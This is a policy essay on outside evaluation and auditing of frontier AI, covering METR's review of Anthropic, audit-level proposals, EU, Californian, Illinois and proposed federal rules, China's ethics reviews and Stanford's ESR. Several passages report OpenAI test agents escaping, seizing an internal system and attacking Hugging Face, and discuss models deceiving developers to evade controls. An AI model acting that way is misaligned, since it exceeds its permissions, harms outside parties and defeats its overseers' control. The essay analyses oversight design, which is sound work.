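Central payment and fixed fees would be the easiest parts to copy. They matter most for commercial evaluators such as Faculty, which have to charge someone for their work. Random assignment is harder because it needs reviewers who can replace one another, and only a handful of organisations have the skills to assess a frontier model. Those organisations also specialise, so a biosecurity group drawn at random to study whether a model sabotages code would do a poor job, however independent it was. Regulators or an industry body could still draw lots among the few evaluators qualified for each subject, or make them rotate between companies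 every year or two. Rotation would add to Anthropic's worry about leaks, because it would spread each laboratory's secrets among more people.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will escape control, and two careful teams might honestly disagree about it. But a second team could check many of the steps that lead to such an estimate. It could repeat a tenth of METR's tests, reread a random sample of transcripts, or check whether Anthropic's redactions fell within the agreed categories. Even a small chance of such a check would give both the reviewer and the company a reason to be careful.

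Better reports on factories changed the factories' conduct because a regulator received them and could punish offenders. METR has no comparable authority behind it. If it finds that Anthropic has crossed an early-warning threshold, the effect depends on what Anthropic decides and on how customers, investors and officials react. More honest reviewing might therefore inform the public better without changing much at Anthropic.

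### Proposals for better access and funding

Several proposals try to make outside review of AI more rigorous or less dependent on the companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, much like existing outside evaluations. Higher levels give auditors more time and internal information, and require them to take less on trust. At Level 4, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Audits at this level would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

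A common scale would stop a company from presenting a quick review as a thorough audit. METR's October review, which relied on a single document from Anthropic, would rank far below what six embedded staff could do in a year. But even the embedded team would struggle to reach Level 4, because it sees Anthropic's records through Anthropic's own systems and would have difficulty detecting anything deliberately hidden.

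Cotra doubts that AI is ready for audits of this kind. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants outside groups to investigate first, as scientists do, and produce evidence that people could later use to write standards. The two approaches are compatible, because auditors could already check whether a company secures its models or follows its own procedures while researchers investigate questions that nobody yet knows how to audit.

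Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, concentrated on what evaluators may see. They distinguished access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and proposed three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers | Minimal |
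| AL2 | Grey-box: they can also see some of its workings, such as the probabilities behind its words | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine its internal workings in full | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 may suit models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 may suit a larger leap in ability, when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They expect AL3 to give the most accurate assessments, because an evaluator with little access may conclude that a model lacks an ability that the test merely failed to bring out. Wider access creates more opportunities for theft, but they think technical protections and safeguards from other industries could probably control this risk.

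METR's position at Anthropic does not fit neatly into the table. Its team can talk to staff and use internal tools, which ordinary evaluators cannot, but AL3 would presumably include access to the architecture, which Anthropic withholds. Neither scale covers who should choose the reviewer, and a company could give a friendly evaluator full white-box access and still get a lenient report.

Pooled funding, which Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025, comes closer to the Gujarat reform. Developers pay into a common fund, and the fund pays the evaluators, so no evaluator depends for its fee on the company it reviews. The contributions could be small by the industry's standards. If five developers each paid $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million a year, about as much as METR would attract if it kept raising money at its recent pace.

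METR's success with donors also suggests that money is not its main constraint. A pooled fund would help more if it also assigned the evaluators and guaranteed their access for a fixed term, so that a company could not shorten a review it disliked. Developers who controlled the fund's board would be choosing their reviewers together, and might all prefer lenient ones. If outsiders controlled it, a developer could refuse to join, or leave after a hostile report, unless the law required it to pay its share and admit whichever evaluator the fund sent.

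## Laws that give outside experts a role: the EU, California, Illinois and proposals in Congress

No law in force in the United States requires an AI developer to admit an outside evaluator. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would put government-licensed reviewers inside the largest laboratories. The European Union has a panel of scientists who can prompt an official investigation of a model, though only officials can act on the findings.

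### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

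All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. The government kept its powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later. The agencies wrote the details of the voluntary scheme over the summer, but the White House did not plan to publish them, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials hold every company to the same standard.

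On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is supposed to hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check its controls, and to set up a committee of directors to read the results. The accord has no legal force, although *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Officials had previously distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development.

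The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes critics who wanted more. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January, a month after the auditors are due to start, so the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against for the first few weeks. Each company chooses its own auditor, and its directors decide what to do about the findings.

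Evaluators have little bargaining power under such arrangements. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI gave SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four days. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will be able to insist on better terms only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

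### How the EU's scientific panel can start an investigation

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

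Article 68 of the Act creates a scientific panel to advise the Office. The Commission selects its members, up to 60 of them, for their technical expertise. They must be independent of AI providers, publish a declaration of their interests and take instructions from nobody. The panel can set off an investigation that might, at the extreme, end with a model's removal from the market:

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" (Article 90). It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
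2. The Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to investigate. An alert does not oblige it to.
3. The Commission can demand documents and other information from the provider (Article 91). The panel may ask it to demand information that the panel needs for its own work.
4. The Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel (Article 92). It can demand access to the model, and to its source code if necessary.
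5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Before the last step, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A provider that withholds information, refuses access or disobeys a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

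This procedure comes close to the division of labour that The Economist recommended, in which experts estimate the risk and officials decide whether to accept it. It also protects the experts from the pressure that METR has described, because no AI company can end a panel member's appointment. But the panel has no right of its own to enter a laboratory. It must base its suspicions on published research, incident reports, leaks or whatever the Commission obtains for it, and an operator's most dangerous work may not appear in any of these.

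The duties on new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require the panel or the Office to publish an alert, so the public may hear of one only if the Commission acts on it publicly.

A provider has two months to challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the Commission misread the Act, misused its powers or broke an essential rule of procedure. The judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments unless they find a manifest error, but they do check whether its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion. They can also set a different fine. Anthropic had no comparable route against the Fable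 order in the United States. A full EU case can take years, however, and the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

### The EU's code of practice and its exemption for research

The AI Act allows a provider to do all its testing in-house, so NPR describes using outside evaluators as a recommendation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, has more demanding rules. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

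Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exemption may matter a good deal, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. The developer chooses the evaluators and sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object to those criteria, but the developer makes the first decision on whether to accept the risk.

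The EU AI Act largely exempts research before release. Article 2 excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the Act's preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not normally apply to a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a provider that puts a model on the market must also consider systemic risks that arose from the model's development.

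The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside these rules, since OpenAI never intended to release it. It would be a strained reading of the Act to say that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet, because the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. The AI Office's strongest powers, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, also depend on the model being on the market. The EU has given its experts the clearest official role of any jurisdiction discussed here, but that role mostly covers products.

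### California's reporting duties and its evaluator laws

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

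Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the agents' seizure of an internal OpenAI system on 4 July would not have qualified as loss of control. It might have qualified as a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

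SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties and gives the state the developer's own account of its risks, but it does not require anyone to hire an outside reviewer. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, one sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to take embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

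Standards and a registry could help developers and officials identify competent evaluators, but they do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind both bills, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Evaluators had told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A registered evaluator is under much the same pressure as an unregistered one if the developer chooses the evaluator, pays for the work and sets the terms of access by contract.

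More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators addressed this problem in a letter in September, asking companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also asked each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. Having several groups would provide something like the back-checks in Gujarat.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

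Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Act's duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

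Each of these developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's safety framework requirements. A company that grows past the threshold after 2028 has 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

An audit of this kind can show whether a company broke its commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate. Suppose one laboratory's framework requires it to test each model for hacking ability once, before release, and another's requires a test every week during training. If the second laboratory misses a week, its auditor has to record a failure, while the first passes although it took less care. A company that expects an audit may therefore prefer modest, vaguely worded commitments unless the state requires detail.

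The public will see more of the developers' own assessments, because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for each new model, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. An auditor can record an alarming finding but cannot make the company stop. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and describes the act as substantially modelled on California's.

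### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance (2026), in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

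It requires two kinds of review. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must commission a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO judges whether the developer follows its own rules and whether its framework, management and safeguards are good enough.

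A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs and check that they are independent of the AI industry. Each developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. The IVO would have much stronger rights than METR had at OpenAI in August. The developer would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, systems and staff, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it refused. A month of refusal could therefore cost up to $30 million, which is a lot for most companies but perhaps not enough to deter one with $5 billion in revenue and something important to hide.

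The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted version, and each redaction needs a justification. If the Justice Department or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it.

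Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would apply an unusual standard. A developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. This is Reviewer A's rule from the example of the $2 billion accident, so Reviewer B's objection about consent would not count. Choosing the rule is a proper job for Congress, but the IVO would have to apply it. An organisation good at estimating whether a model will sabotage its developer may have no special skill at valuing the medicines or software the model might produce. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, so an IVO could weigh gains to a company's customers against risks to strangers.

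The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict. It loses the licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious verifier will therefore put every weakness in writing. But the developer can look for a less strict verifier when the contract ends.

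An IVO cannot order a developer to do anything. The bill punishes a very large developer for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not directly for rejecting a recommendation. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The government would have few ways to make a company fix a serious but less urgent weakness, unless the Under Secretary's regulations supplied some. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix such weaknesses earlier.

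### Emergency orders and internal models

The Secretary's emergency power would cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order can take effect before the Secretary makes a full finding, and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing, where it may see all the information behind the order and the Secretary must show that the evidence is adequate. A final order needs written reasons, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. A company that breaks an order could have to pay $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

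Compared with the Fable order, this would have given Anthropic written grounds and access to the evidence, but not a quick route to court. No judge may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary has 30 days to decide after a request for a hearing, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A federal court in Washington can strike down a final order as arbitrary, a test much easier to meet than the one in *Changji*.

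The bill would also bar officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the Fable order, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had also cited foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is an ordinary export control matter.

The FRONTIER Act is clearer about internal models than any law already passed. It would require IVOs to examine the risks of internal use, and large developers to send the government a summary of those risks, normally every three months. Any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if it injured nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If this rule had applied in July, OpenAI would arguably have had until 7 July to report that its agents had seized an internal system. The attack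 on Hugging Face peaked several days after that date.

The bill still leaves a gap for laboratories that sell nothing, because a developer counts as large only if it passes both the spending and revenue thresholds. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training models but had no revenue would owe incident reports and could receive an emergency order, but would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. The revenue thresholds in California and Illinois have a similar effect. Revenue thresholds save small firms the cost of compliance, which is sensible for most of the economy, but revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a research programme. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

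The bill would both add to state laws and replace them, barring states from imposing their own requirements that AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. But if Congress passed the bill and a later administration neglected it, states could not compensate by ordering their own audits.

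The table shows who would do what. It omits California's two evaluator laws because they deal more with reviewers' qualifications than with their powers.

| Measure | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can compel | Who decides on the findings | Internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nothing | Developer's directors | Not specified |
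| EU AI Act, scientific panel | Commission | Commission | Nothing directly; the Commission can demand documents and access | Commission, subject to EU courts | Mostly exempt |
| California SB 53 | No reviewer required | – | – | Developer; attorney general enforces | Yes, through regular risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No power to order changes | Developer; attorney general enforces | Probably, where the framework covers them |
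| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Access to records, staff and systems | Developer; federal and state attorneys general enforce | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Access, and a written response to its findings | Developer; Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Yes |

### The argument over licensing and private verification

None of the American measures requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for the most capable models and a government power to block those that prove too dangerous. That power would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the FRONTIER Act work continues until the Secretary can identify an imminent catastrophe. By then the model may already have spread or escaped.

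Critics suspect the motives of a company that asks for regulation of its own industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its smaller rivals more than itself. The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If compliance costs each company $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

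High thresholds largely answer that version of the complaint, since a firm with $100 million in revenue would not need an IVO. A more persistent danger is that the largest developers, who understand the technology best, will help write the tests and choose ones they already pass. But a company's interest in a rule does not settle whether the rule is good. Anthropic would also be giving the power to block to a government that had just shut down two of its models, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

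Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is wary of a licensing agency because it would concentrate power over a general-purpose technology in the hands of officials, who may move slowly or use that power for political ends. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed instead that the government authorise and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers who volunteered. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's new law on verification standards, would similarly have made certification a defence in some injury claims.

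The Fable order gives some support to Ball's distrust of officials with the power to block. But his own scheme rewards certified developers with protection from lawsuits. Developers that expect expensive lawsuits have the most to gain, so companies may join for the protection rather than the scrutiny. The scheme also weakens liability, which other critics of licensing regard as the best alternative to licensing. Weil's approach would make developers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. This would preserve their incentive to prevent harm and let them decide how much verification to buy.

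Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Every developer must buy the services of one. Competition is supposed to produce better methods than a government agency could devise, and the threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep the private regulators honest. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs follow this pattern fairly closely, though they have less power over developers than a regulator normally would. Fathom similarly praises the bill as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers whose methods can improve without a new law.

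Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits may repeat a mistake made in finance before the 2008 crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could switch to another agency, and risky mortgage bonds received top grades. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed and that the Gujarat trial also supports.

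Competition makes the problem worse if a developer can consult several verifiers before hiring one. Suppose five licensed verifiers each independently have a 90% chance of noticing a serious weakness. A developer assigned one at random would have a 10% chance of avoiding detection. If it could ask all five for a preliminary opinion and hire any that saw no problem, its chance would rise to 41%, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. Assigning verifiers, or requiring developers to disclose every verifier they had approached, would remove much of this advantage.

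Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also mentions the rating agencies, but would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that tests electrical goods for safety. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but doubts that laboratories should grade their own work or that government agencies can hire enough people who understand it. Underwriters Laboratories charges manufacturers for its tests, so payment by the tested company does not always corrupt the tester. But its early backers were insurers, who lost money when faulty products started fires. AI verifiers have no such backers yet, and Lorica notes that insurers would struggle to price risks with little historical data.

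A legal duty can also change how companies treat reviewers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worried instead about companies volunteering for tests mainly to reassure the public, and thought strong legal requirements could prevent that. Both may be right about different companies. OpenAI extended METR's visit in August when it could have refused. A company doing only the legal minimum might not have extended it, but without a legal duty, a company that wanted no reviewers would have had none.

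Private verification also depends on the government's ability to tell good verifiers from bad ones. Fathom wants verifiers held accountable for real-world outcomes, which works well where failures are common, as with factory emissions, but catastrophes should be rare. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing one every year, the government could expect to wait about ten years for the first, and would then learn about only one verifier. Until then it would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the same scarce experts that private verification was meant to save it from hiring.

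## Ethics review before research starts: China's national rules and Stanford's review board

China requires some AI projects, including those at private companies, to pass an ethics review before they begin, whereas the EU largely exempts research before release. Stanford University also reviews AI research plans in advance. It has no legal power to require this review, but it withholds grants until researchers have addressed the harm their work might do to society.

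### Who reviews AI research in China

China's general rules are the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and animals, and other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A university, hospital, research institute or company that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas, a term the rules do not define.

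The committee needs at least seven members, including scientists in the field, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. The organisation doing the research provides the committee's staff, offices and budget, and must ensure that the committee can work independently.

Ten government departments issued separate rules for AI in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' integrity newsletter, *清风物语* (2026), reprints the full text. An organisation without a suitable ethics committee can send its projects to a service centre, a new kind of body that local authorities or ministries may set up and supervise. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot in May, first in provinces that have national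 zones for AI innovation.

Before work starts, the project leader must submit a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a project plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended products. The committee considers whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits, whether users can control the system and intervene in it, and whether someone can trace what it did from its logs. The committee also looks at bias, transparency and privacy. A committee that took the questions about control and emergencies seriously would have asked OpenAI what staff should do if the agents in its hacking tests escaped.

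The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Under the 2023 rules, two-thirds of the members present must support the decision. The committee checks on approved projects, usually at least once a year, and may suspend or end them.

### Projects that need outside experts

Some projects also need a review by outside experts after the committee has approved them. China Electronics News lists three kinds of AI work:

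- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide how society thinks
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A provincial authority or the national ministry in charge of the industry appoints the panel, whereas in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act the developer picks the reviewers. The panel has at least five members, including leading scientists in the field and specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Members may not review a project that their own committee approved. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on an opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on that opinion.

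The experts check whether the committee's opinion is lawful and its risk assessment reasonable. They also take into account "the requirements of technology development" and the state of Chinese science. A panel could treat those requirements as a reason to approve risky work in a field where China is behind.

The list also shows what worries the government most. A model that can sway public opinion clearly needs review by outside experts, but an unreleased model that finds software flaws needs it only if officials regard the model as an autonomous system for a dangerous setting. The AI rules also waive this review if registration, filing or licensing under other rules, such as those on generative AI, already covers ethics.

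Companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms with the state, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A company that skipped the review might therefore have trouble launching its product, but one that kept its model internal might have nothing to file, so officials would have to learn about the project in some other way.

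### Appeals, penalties and the lack of figures

A researcher who objects to a refusal must appeal to the committee or service centre that issued it. The AI rules allow three working days to appeal, which is very little time to answer a technical objection. If the committee finds the appeal well founded, it has seven working days to decide again. Neither set of rules mentions an appeal to anyone else. Anthropic would have been in much the same position if it had appealed the Fable order within the Commerce Department.

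Under the 2023 rules, authorities can punish an organisation or its staff for obtaining approval by fraud, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved or obstructing a review. They can also punish committee members who falsify documents or abuse their position. Offenders may also face civil claims and prosecution.

Neither set of rules specifies fines. The AI rules refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty for a reckless experiment depends on those laws. The organisation that did the research is mainly responsible for investigating breaches, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or the people who run it are under suspicion.

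There appear to be no public figures on how often Chinese committees change or refuse AI projects. Organisations must report on their committees' work to a national platform by 31 March each year, so the government may well have figures, but the rules do not require it to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committees are strict or approve almost everything.

### Why human-subjects boards leave out harm to society

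American universities have long reviewed research on people through institutional review boards (IRBs). These boards grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* explains that an IRB can refuse a study or require changes, but only because of the study's effects on participants.

This limit is deliberate. Under federal rules, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (quoted by Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The rule is defensible because a board that could weigh every later use of a discovery might block research whose conclusions it disliked.

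Much AI research never reaches an IRB because it studies algorithms rather than people. A team may need approval to ask 20 students to try a harmless chatbot, but may not need it to train a hacking agent on public code, even if the agent could shut down a hospital, because the patients are not research subjects.

### How Stanford holds back a grant

Stanford started its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. It works with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research across the university:

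1. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will design the research to reduce them.
2. HAI chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. At least two professors, usually from different fields, read each of these proposals and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
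4. The panel either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI takes the final decision.

In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the ESR began asking what they would do about it. The professors who review the statements comment anonymously at first, because they are judging colleagues they may have to work with.

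In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all 6 large-grant proposals and 10 of the small-grant ones, or 39% of the total, and eventually supported all 41.

Some researchers made firm commitments. After the panel asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the team building them agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to detect stress at work with a device that employers might use to spy on staff. That team promised to explain the device's privacy protections in every paper, which may influence other researchers but would not stop an employer from misusing the device.

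Researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford CASBS, the university centre that helps to run the review. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, and one of them was thinking of rebuilding a whole project around privacy. Some had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of the review, so other researchers might be less enthusiastic.

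The panel's comments are better evidence. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. But one medical researcher complained that it did not help to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. The ESR mainly helps researchers find and reduce risks, and helps them less in deciding whether to accept the risks that remain.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). One team planned a model to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the team first offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists,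 found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the ESR for help, so the ESR developed guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

When no feasible precaution is enough, the panel explains its objections to the researchers and informs the funder. Stanford HAI did not report how often this has happened. Refusals seem to be rare at AI conferences. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021. Conferences review papers after the research is finished, so their reviewers can keep a dangerous method out of the proceedings but cannot prevent an accident in the laboratory.

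### How reliably experts judge research plans

Advance review works only as well as reviewers can judge a plan on paper. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree about proposals for AI safety research. They had ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, score 135 proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6.

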